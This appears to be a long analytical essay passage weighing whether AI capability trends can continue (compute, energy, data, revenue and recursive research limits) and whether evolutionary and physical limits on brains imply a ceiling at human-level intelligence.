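The three trends behind Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute have different histories. Compute per dollar has improved steadily for six decades, while spending on hardware has grown at its present rate for only about one. Algorithms have improved mostly through many small changes. Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old result, such as the 2012 score of the image-recognition network AlexNet.

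| Input | Growth per year | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 | 3,300 |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 | 91 million |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |
| Training compute | 4 times | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |

Training compute grows with the first two inputs, whose product is 3.75, close to the observed fourfold rate.

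The rate of improvement in algorithms is the hardest to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for language models. Those that cover the whole process of making a model range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10 per year. One analysis of pre-training alone finds a factor of 2.5 per year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. Over twenty years, a yearly factor of 2.5 compounds to about 90 million and a yearly factor of 10 compounds to 10<sup>20</sup>, so a twenty-year projection of effective compute deserves little trust.

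### Twenty years of energy

Training compute cannot grow fourfold a year for twenty years, and a rough energy calculation is enough to show it. Suppose that a leading training run uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that its chips perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, which is about the right order of magnitude for current AI hardware. The run then needs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, or about 140 gigawatt-hours. Suppose also that chips become more energy-efficient as quickly as they become cheaper, by 1.5 times a year. After twenty years, one run would need

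(5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 4<sup>20</sup>) / (10<sup>12</sup> × 1.5<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules.

The world uses roughly 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year, counting fuel and electricity together, so the run would consume more than 250 years' worth. Energy per run would pass 1% of annual world use after about ten years and 100% after about fourteen. Large errors in the starting figures would barely change this timing. If today's chips were ten times more efficient than assumed, energy per run would reach the world's annual total only two and a half years later.

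Budgets would run out even sooner. A hardware budget of $1 billion that grew 2.5 times a year would approach $10 trillion after ten years, close to a tenth of current annual world output.

The trend in training compute must therefore slow well before 2046. The extrapolation argument could still hold, because machines may reach human level before the slowdown. METR's slowest trend reaches tasks of one working year in early 2030, and four years of fourfold annual growth would multiply training compute by only about 250. Developers could also keep improving algorithms after they can no longer afford larger runs.

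### Running out of text

Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data it learns from, and developers get the best results by increasing both at about the same rate. If compute grows fourfold each year, the data must therefore roughly double each year, which makes it about a million times larger after twenty years. People don't write nearly that fast, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade, a problem often called the data wall.

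Models can write more training text, but if each model learns from the unfiltered output of the last, quality stops improving and may decline. The more promising approach is to train on examples that are better than the model's usual output. Developers let a model use extra compute on a problem, keep the best results, and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, using search to find better moves than its network would have chosen and then training the network on them.

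The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won. Programming and mathematics offer similar checks, and simulations can supply experience in other fields, but work that calls for judgement has no such check. The shortage of data is therefore likely to slow some abilities much more than others.

Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that concludes most algorithmic improvements make better use of the same data, and an essay by Beren Millidge that argues most algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. If Millidge is right, some of the gains will not recur, because developers can remove the worst web pages from a training set only once. But they can keep making new exercises for post-training, and AI may help them.

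### Paying for chips and power

AI companies hope that revenue from their products will pay for larger models. Cunningham and colleagues report that this revenue has grown about threefold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold growth in hardware spending, although investors still finance most of the companies' spending. Revenue growth is also limited, because sales of $10 billion that tripled every year would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's present output, in less than nine years.

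Companies could exceed that ceiling only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. There is little sign of this yet. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may be slow to notice such changes, but the growth they expect is far too small to sustain current spending trends.

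Chips and power cause further delays. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips, so doubling the chips may not double the useful work. Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments might also slow development deliberately, particularly after a serious accident, though competition between countries discourages this.

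The main counterargument to all these limits is that AI is becoming more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if hardware budgets stop growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Cheaper work of the same quality would transform the economy, but it wouldn't by itself give machines new abilities.

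Efficiency gains may also depend on the growth in compute that they are supposed to replace. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until developers can afford more compute. The limit is less sharp in practice, but some of the most important algorithms help large models much more than small ones. If that is typical, progress in algorithms will slow when growth in compute slows.

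### When research gets harder

As a field matures, each advance tends to take more effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, steady progress will require ever more researchers.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher after about 15 months. They say this is slightly too optimistic if the laboratory's budget stays fixed, because the tenfold rate includes rising spending. At their rate for falling costs alone, fourfold a year, the same increase would take about two years (log 18 / log 4 = 2.1). That is still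 much faster than the chip industry's expansion of its workforce, which took half a century.

Researchers also need to run experiments, which weakens this reply. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If eighteen times as many AI researchers shared the same compute for experiments, they would spend much of their time waiting for results. They could choose better experiments, but nobody has established to what extent that can substitute for more compute.

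### When AI does AI research

AI that improves AI could do more than offset these brakes. It could make growth accelerate, because each improved system would be better at producing the next. Ord sets out a standard economic model of how this might happen:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*A* is the efficiency of AI systems, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. A larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research, *L* is the available compute multiplied by *A*, since more efficient systems do more work with the same chips. With compute fixed, this gives

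d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>.

Growth is exponential if *λ* equals *β*, faster if *λ* is larger, and slower if *β* is larger. So even complete automation would not guarantee acceleration. In the accelerating case, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date in the equation, but Ord does not expect this in reality. Each cycle of improvement takes time, and the growth curve can't approach vertical unless that time shrinks towards zero. A laboratory that needs months to train each new system could still progress very rapidly, but not infinitely fast.

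Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether today's AI systems have crossed the threshold at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that about 15% more algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown at about the same rate as research effort. So if a one-point improvement in AI made research at least 15% more productive, it would lead to the next one-point improvement, and progress could sustain itself.

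They estimate that each point raises engineers' productivity by at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

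Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold, the highest estimate they cite, and growth in research effort stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return would be 17% per point, above the original threshold. Current progress probably doesn't sustain itself, but the margin is too small and uncertain to support a forecast of more than a year or two.

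Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's contribution is growing. In Anthropic's comparison of AI with its own researchers, Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies benefit from such claims, and OpenAI's figure measures use rather than results. Still, a company short of compute probably wouldn't divert so much of it to a tool that didn't help.

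But AI is much better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who spent 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Uneven progress can produce a burst of growth that soon fades. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot, even making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

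Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow, checkable abilities than across all abilities. Faster progress at optimising code would raise many test scores without necessarily improving abstraction. A narrow system might discover a method that helped machines learn more broadly, but that possibility isn't enough to support the extrapolation argument.

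### What slower compute growth would do to the dates

If AI does not take over its own research, a slowdown in compute could delay the forecasts considerably. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that time horizons depend on effective compute and that algorithms improve only as fast as the growth in experimental compute allows. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

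future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons. In the model, more labour cannot make up for a shortage of compute, so AI researchers alone cannot drive an acceleration. When Whitfill and colleagues included contributions from human researchers, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

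OpenAI projects that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

To check their assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, but the gains seemed to weaken slightly for the largest models. When they included that weakening in their forecast, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Two families of older models are weak evidence either way. METR's later results show horizons growing much faster since 2024 than the steady trend in the forecast, so its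 exact dates are probably too late.

The model can still show how much growth could slow before the extrapolation argument fails. Suppose hardware budgets stopped growing in February 2026. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, by 1.5 times a year instead of 4, and horizons would double every 670 days instead of every 196. The table shows when a machine that started with Opus 4.6's horizons would reach a horizon of one working year.

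| Required success rate | Compute keeps growing 4 times a year | Budgets stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Early 2030 | 2039 |
| 80% | Late 2031 | 2045 |
| 99% | 2036 | 2060 |

If budgets stopped growing entirely, the forecast of about 2046 would still hold at the lower two success rates, though only just at 80%, but it would fail at 99%. Weaker returns to compute would delay all the dates in the right-hand column, and AI that could do research with less compute would make them earlier.

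## Whether evolution stopped at a limit

According to the ceiling argument, machines that reach human-level intelligence will get no further, because our ancestors' brains got no further. Its first three premises are biological: selection favoured greater intelligence, selection has stopped increasing it, and the increase stopped because greater intelligence was unattainable. The strongest case for a limit starts from the physical constraints that neuroscientists have found on brains.

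### What signals cost

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a thin fibre called an axon. The signals are brief electrical pulses, and each one uses energy because the cell must then pump charged atoms back across its membrane. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and about 60% in newborns. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) report in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that the grey matter of the cortex, which contains the circuits that process information, uses more than 75% of its energy for signalling.

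Each pulse uses so much energy that the average neuron in the human cortex can sustain less than one a second. A brain therefore can't become much more powerful just by firing faster. Adding neurons also takes more energy, in proportion to their number, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. If people had twice as many neurons, the brain's share of the body's resting energy use would rise from a fifth to a third (40 parts in 120).

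### Wiring and delay

Connections take up most of the space in the cortex. Axons and dendrites fill about 60% of the grey matter. Long-range axons form a separate tissue, the white matter, which occupies 44% of the human cortex.

White matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get bigger, for a geometrical reason. The number of long fibres rises roughly in proportion to the volume of grey matter, *G*, and their average length rises with its cube root. The volume of white matter, *W*, is therefore

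*W* ∝ *G* × *G*<sup>1/3</sup> = *G*<sup>4/3</sup>.

Larger brains also have a slightly thicker cortex, and adjusting for this lowers the exponent from 1.33 to about 1.23. Measurements from 59 mammal species fit that figure closely. At this rate, white matter's share of the cortex increases gradually as brains grow. If human grey matter doubled, white matter would grow to 2.3 times its current volume, and its share would rise from 44% to 48%. With ten times as much grey matter, the share would be 57%.

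Delay is a harder problem. Douglas Fox's Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that an axon twice as thick uses twice the energy but carries pulses only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in every dimension, its volume would grow eightfold, and pulses would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. By this rule, that would require axons four times as thick. Each axon would then have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, so it would take up 32 times the volume in a brain only eight times as large.

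As real brains get bigger, they compromise by dividing into more specialised areas, so that most signals stay local, and by allowing longer delays between areas. Signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Having fewer long connections also seems to reduce ability. In a study of 29 healthy people that Fox describes, those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory.

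### Noise in thin axons

Smaller neurons would save space and shorten distances, but they are noisy. An axon carries a pulse by opening ion channels, proteins that act as gates for charged atoms. The channels are so small that heat alone can open or shut them, and an axon needs many of them to be reliable. The ratio of signal to noise grows with the square root of the number of channels, so doubling it takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. In a very thin axon, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false pulse.

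Because axons this thin are hard to record from, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated them in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. In an axon 200 nanometres wide, false pulses appeared about once a second, and the timing of real ones became less precise as they travelled. Over two millimetres, the information in each pulse fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Below 80 to 100 nanometres, false pulses became so frequent that communication broke down.

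The short-range axons of cortical neurons average about 300 nanometres wide. They could shrink to about a third of that width before failing completely, but they would lose accuracy much sooner. In Fox's article, Laughlin says axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres, which would leave less room to shrink. Shrinking the body of a neuron also has drawbacks. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that very small compartments of a neuron have no room for the mitochondria needed to supply energy for their pulses.

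These constraints interact, because thinner axons are noisier, thicker ones use more space and energy, and more neurons need longer connections. But Laughlin, who produced much of the best evidence for a limit, doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He told Fox that they more likely face "a law of diminishing returns", with each further improvement taking more resources and achieving less.

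### Four explanations for a halt

Evolution could have stopped increasing human intelligence even if there is no limit on what brains can do. The disadvantages of greater intelligence may have grown too large, small changes may no longer have improved the brain's design, or there may not have been enough time. We would expect different things under each explanation.

| Why selection might stop raising intelligence | What we would expect to find |
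|---|---|
| A physical limit makes more intelligence impossible | No species or person far beyond the human average |
| More intelligence costs more than it gains | Brains that grow when food becomes easier to get |
| Small changes to the existing design all make it worse | Better designs in lineages that started elsewhere |
| Too few generations have passed | Helpful genetic variants that are still spreading |

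In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) propose a test that separates such explanations. They designed it for medical enhancement, but it applies equally well here. Anyone who hopes to improve on an evolved trait should ask why we have not already evolved to be that way. A good answer might be that conditions have changed and an old trade-off is out of date, that evolution could not reach the improvement, or that the improvement serves human values without helping anyone reproduce. Evolution never produced titanium skeletons, for example, because organisms cannot make continuous metal, so the lack of them is not evidence that bone is better. If no answer fits, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. The ceiling argument holds only if every such answer fails for intelligence.

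### Elephants, whales and birds

Biology allows brains larger than ours. An elephant's is about three times as large, and some whales' weigh 5 to 10 kilograms, compared with 1.4 for ours. But size is a poor guide to ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

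Whales may be a clearer exception. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, while studies of people report averages from 10 to 21 billion. If that is right, a mammal can have more cortical neurons than we do. It doesn't follow that pilot whales are more intelligent, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against ranking species on a single scale of intelligence.

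Among primates, our brains are unusual mainly for their number of neurons. We have about 86 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates, doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows this primate pattern, with no sign of it breaking down at our size. If the pattern continued, a primate brain as large as an elephant's would have about 260 billion neurons. Nobody knows how well such a brain would work, since its signals would have further to travel.

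Birds show that brains can pack neurons more densely than ours do. *Bird brains*, a 2016 study by Olkowicz and colleagues, found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows and ravens, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and more of them are in the forebrain. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens, whose brains weigh only about 15 grams, performed about as well as great apes on tests of physical and social reasoning.

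Flight probably explains the difference, because a heavy brain hinders a bird more than an ape. Mammals started from another design, and there may be no path from it to the birds' design in which every small step is an improvement. Mammals would then be at a local optimum, which selection cannot leave but an engineer can by making many changes at once. The evidence for this is only suggestive. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that bird neurons lack some of the long connections that mammals have, so birds may need more neurons for the same computation. Birds' neurons might also be less densely packed if their brains were as large as ours.

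In Fox's article, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth draws a more pessimistic lesson from other species. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet Roth finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. Such convergence usually suggests that a solution is mature and has little room for improvement. But these circuits are all made of neurons and ion channels, so the animals may have converged on the best arrangement of those parts, which need not be the best way to think.

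### Calories and childbirth

Energy offers the clearest test of whether the demands of larger brains limited their growth, because our ancestors' supply seems to have increased. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's article, Herculano-Houzel argues that great apes could not get enough energy for both a big body and a big brain. Their brains already use about 9% of their energy, and they spend up to eight hours a day foraging. Cooking made food easier to digest, which provided more calories for the same effort. She estimates that our ancestors' brains then grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion in modern humans.

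If this account is correct, the apparent ceiling on ape brain size was a limit on how much energy apes could get from their food. The account is weakest on timing, because Herculano-Houzel dates the use of fire to transform food to around 1.5 million years ago, while many archaeologists find good evidence of regular fire use only much later. Wherever the energy came from, brains that use so much of it are unlikely to have tripled in size unless they helped their owners reproduce. That supports the premise that selection favoured greater intelligence, though some of the benefit may have come from other uses of a large brain.

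The energy for a larger brain is much easier to get now. A resting adult uses roughly 1,500 kilocalories a day, and the brain takes about 300 of them. Twice as many neurons would need another 300, or about four slices of bread. A forager who needed those extra calories might have starved in a bad season.

Childbirth also made larger brains dangerous, though not impossible, because walking upright restricts the width of the pelvis, which a baby's head has to pass through. Caesarean sections have partly removed this constraint. Evolution could also have left more of the brain's growth until after birth, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a longer period of immaturity was far riskier for our ancestors than it is today.

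### Trade-offs between mental abilities

More of a mental ability is not always better, even when it costs no extra energy. Consider how long a forager should stay at a berry bush. Picking slows as the bush empties, and walking to the next one takes time. If she can gather a share 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup> of the berries in *t* minutes, and the walk takes 10 minutes, her average rate is

(1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/10</sup>) / (*t* + 10).

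She gathers the most per hour if she leaves after about 11 minutes. She would gather 25% less per hour if her attention held her there for 30 minutes, and 37% less if she wandered off after three. Many mental tasks likewise require people to choose when to stop searching, give up on a method or make a decision. Drugs that sharpen attention fit this pattern. In 2005, Randall and colleagues found that the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs.

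One ability can also interfere with another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an apparently limitless memory who struggled to recognise faces, because he remembered each changing expression separately. Abstraction requires leaving details out, so a perfect memory might well hinder it, though a single case proves little. Once selection has balanced two such abilities, improving one further does more harm than good, so evolution stops there.

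Trade-offs of this kind explain why intelligence stopped increasing without assuming any limit on intelligence as a whole. They also depend on circumstances. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that constant alertness to predators once mattered more than the ability to concentrate on a page of text, but that concentration matters more for an office worker. Trade-offs among abilities cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. If every gain in reasoning required an equal loss elsewhere, we would expect people who reason well to do worse on other tests.

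### Differences among living people

The human average can't be a physical limit on intelligence, because many people are well above it. Their bodies and diets are ordinary, and their brains are not much larger than other people's. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, which would mean that size accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, studies have also found that one person's cortex can have at least twice as many neurons as another's.

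Twin studies typically attribute at least half of the variation in adult IQ scores within the populations they cover to genetic differences. Those differences involve thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has all the helpful ones. So even the most able person alive is unlikely to be at the limit of what human genes could produce.

A defender of the ceiling argument can reply that much of this variation may consist of slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. The most able people would then be those with the fewest such mutations, and a genome with none would mark the limit. This may be true, but it would place the limit above everyone who has ever lived, and changing the brain's design might still improve on it.

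### Whether there was enough time

A helpful mutation can take a very long time to spread. If each copy raises reproductive success by a fraction *s*, the number of generations needed to go from a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of the population's gene copies to a share *p*<sub>1</sub> is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / (*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))].

A mutation with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and colleagues give this figure for a recessive mutation, which helps only people who inherit two copies, but it applies to one where each copy helps. A recessive mutation would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

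Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations. In that time, a gene variant with a 0.1% advantage would have spread from a frequency of 10% to only 15%. Evolution has therefore had little time to adapt our brains to mathematics, writing or office work through new mutations.

But selection can act much faster on differences that already exist. Suppose that half the variation in IQ is genetic and that parents, weighted by their number of children, average one point above their generation as a whole. Their children's generation would average about half a point higher than the last, and at that rate a gain of 15 points would take only 30 generations, or 750 years. Lack of time can therefore explain why rare new mutations have not spread, but not, by itself, why a population with so much inherited variation would have stopped getting smarter. If it did stop, either selection for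 intelligence must have been weak or the disadvantages of higher intelligence must have cancelled its benefits.

### Miles's two ceilings

Miles argues that intelligence stopped at a low ceiling in most animals because cleverness makes social groups unstable. Intelligent primates are better at cheating one another, so only small groups hold together. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Such groups are too small for the division of labour and learning across generations that advanced thought depends on.

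Our ancestors escaped through language, which the biologist John Maynard Smith counted as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life. Culture could then unite thousands of unrelated people. Miles thinks that selection stopped acting on intelligence at that point, and that the level our ancestors had reached therefore became a second and final ceiling.

The final step is the weakest, because culture can create selection as well as remove it. Over the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, dairy farming has favoured people who can digest milk as adults, and about 35% of adults worldwide now can. Language and complicated tools could have favoured intelligence in the same way. Traits also deteriorate without selection because harmful mutations accumulate, as they did in cave fish that lost their eyes. A species that had escaped selection for intelligence would therefore slowly become less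 intelligent.

In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues concluded from nearly a thousand skulls that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people had come to rely on knowledge held by the group. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data the next year and found no such decline. Even a real decline would be hard to interpret, because smaller brains can come with smaller bodies and are not necessarily less capable. But it would fit a change in the advantages or disadvantages of large brains better than it would fit the idea that evolution had reached an upper limit.

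### The first species to build a civilisation

By contrast, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that we filled that niche because we got there first, and that there is no reason to think we are the best biology could do.

The reasoning depends on culture changing faster than brains evolve. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a blog post that makes a similar argument, notes that brains like a chimpanzee's took about five million years to evolve into ours, while the first farms appeared only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence was rising slowly and civilisation began soon after it passed some threshold, the first civilised species would still be close to that threshold when it began to wonder about its own intelligence. It would be a coincidence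 if that threshold were also the highest intelligence that physics allows.

However, people had brains of about the present size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Civilisation may have had to wait for a stable climate, larger populations or accumulated knowledge. Our ancestors may have been more than clever enough for it long before it began, so we could be some way above the minimum. The delay also makes it less likely that civilisation interrupted a steady rise, as the blog post suggests it did, and more likely that the rise had already slowed as the drawbacks caught up with the benefits.

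Neither Bostrom's explanation nor Miles's requires that evolution reached a maximum, although the two disagree about nearly everything else.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the premise that more intelligence was unattainable. Making a brain of neurons more intelligent brings steeply increasing burdens, and for a primate that had to find its own food and give birth through a narrow pelvis, further gains probably stopped being worth them. It is less certain that selection has stopped altogether, because a slow rise or fall in intelligence over the past few thousand years would be hard to detect. Evolved brains may also have a physical limit somewhere above the most able people, but neither the evidence about neurons nor the comparisons with other animals show that it lies at human level. Whether computers face any of the same burdens is a separate question.

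## Whether limits on brains apply to machines

The fourth premise of the ceiling argument is that whatever stopped human intelligence from rising would stop machines too. The main limits on human intelligence were probably food supply, childbirth and the physics of nerve cells, and the first two don't apply to a data centre. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, because they depend on one organ with a particular cell count, energy supply and signalling speed, and other systems could escape some or all of those constraints. But computers have physical limits of their own, and some limits might apply to any mind.

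### Brains and computers compared

The size and speed figures in this table come from Carlsmith, who takes some of them from Bostrom. The entries on memory, copying and lifespan also draw on Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | Many megawatts |
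| Switching rate | At most a few hundred times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | At most a few hundred metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Memory | Limited and unreliable | Exact, and owners can add more |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact, including everything learned |
| Lifespan | Decades | Programs can move to new hardware |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be before its parts can no longer communicate quickly enough to work together. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. The delays that force large brains to divide into specialised areas would therefore affect a computer only if it were far larger than a brain.

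Slow switching also limits how many steps a brain can take in a row. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online book chapter, puts the limit for rapid thought at about 100 sequential steps, so brains rely on doing many things at once. A computer can do this too, and can also take millions of steps in a row. Counting steps somewhat overstates the computer's advantage, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires and a circuit does much less in one clock cycle.

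Brains cannot be copied, so training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first. A developer, however, can duplicate a trained program as easily as any other file. If a thousand copies then work on different problems, the developer can average the adjustments to their weights, so that each copy benefits from what the others learned.

Machines share some of the brain's difficulties. Their chips need energy, give off heat and spend much of their time moving data, and very small transistors are noisy, as very thin axons are. But digital circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1, which stops small errors from building up. Designers who can't shrink a chip any further can also use more chips.

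One of the brain's limits might help people think abstractly. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people can take in and pass on very little information compared with how much they process, so they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can read several books in seconds might never need such models. If Lawrence is right, machines could be worse at abstraction because they lack this limit. GPT-6 Astra's private shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games shows that a machine can form compact descriptions when they are useful, though only in a very simple world.

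### How efficient the brain already is

Brains compare best with machines on energy efficiency. In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued that the brain performs nearly as much computation as physics allows for the power it uses, at least for conventional designs.

The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

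*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree. At body temperature *E* is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts could power about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. The brain probably needs no more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is seven million times fewer, so there seems to be a great deal of room for improvement.

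Useful operations need far more than the theoretical minimum energy, which removes most of the apparent room for improving on the brain's energy efficiency. A bit held with only the minimum energy is as likely to be wrong as right. The chance of an error falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, so an error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> takes about 50 times the minimum. Multiplying two numbers, even at low precision, takes hundreds of such bit operations. Sending signals along wires also uses energy, and longer wires use more. Allowing for these energy requirements, Cannell put the brain close to the practical limit.

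The calculation depends on how much computation the brain performs. At 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the brain would be 100 times less efficient than at 10<sup>15</sup>. Landauer's principle also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid the limit, but nobody has built a large, useful one. Still, Cannell's conclusion fits what engineers have achieved so far. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the brain performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, about 50 times the 10<sup>12</sup> assumed earlier for current AI chips.

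If Cannell is right, the extrapolation argument has a problem, because chips whose efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 each year would catch up with the brain in about ten years, and the improvement would then have to slow sharply.

Cannell's estimate of the brain's efficiency gives much less support to the ceiling argument, because a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. At 20 megawatts, a million times that power, chips 50 times less efficient than a brain could do 20,000 times as much computation as a brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2,000 an hour, or less than $900 a year for each brain's worth of computation. The chips would cost far more, but developers are already investing in sites that draw a gigawatt, 50 times as much power as in this example. Inefficiency makes machine minds expensive but doesn't limit what they can do. Cannell used his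 estimate to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion, and he expects machines to surpass people.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

This extra computation might produce only a faster mind. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, repeats the writer Vernor Vinge's point that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that a mind running faster than its surroundings has more time to consider each observation but receives less information per hour of its own thought. The returns to speed alone may therefore level off.

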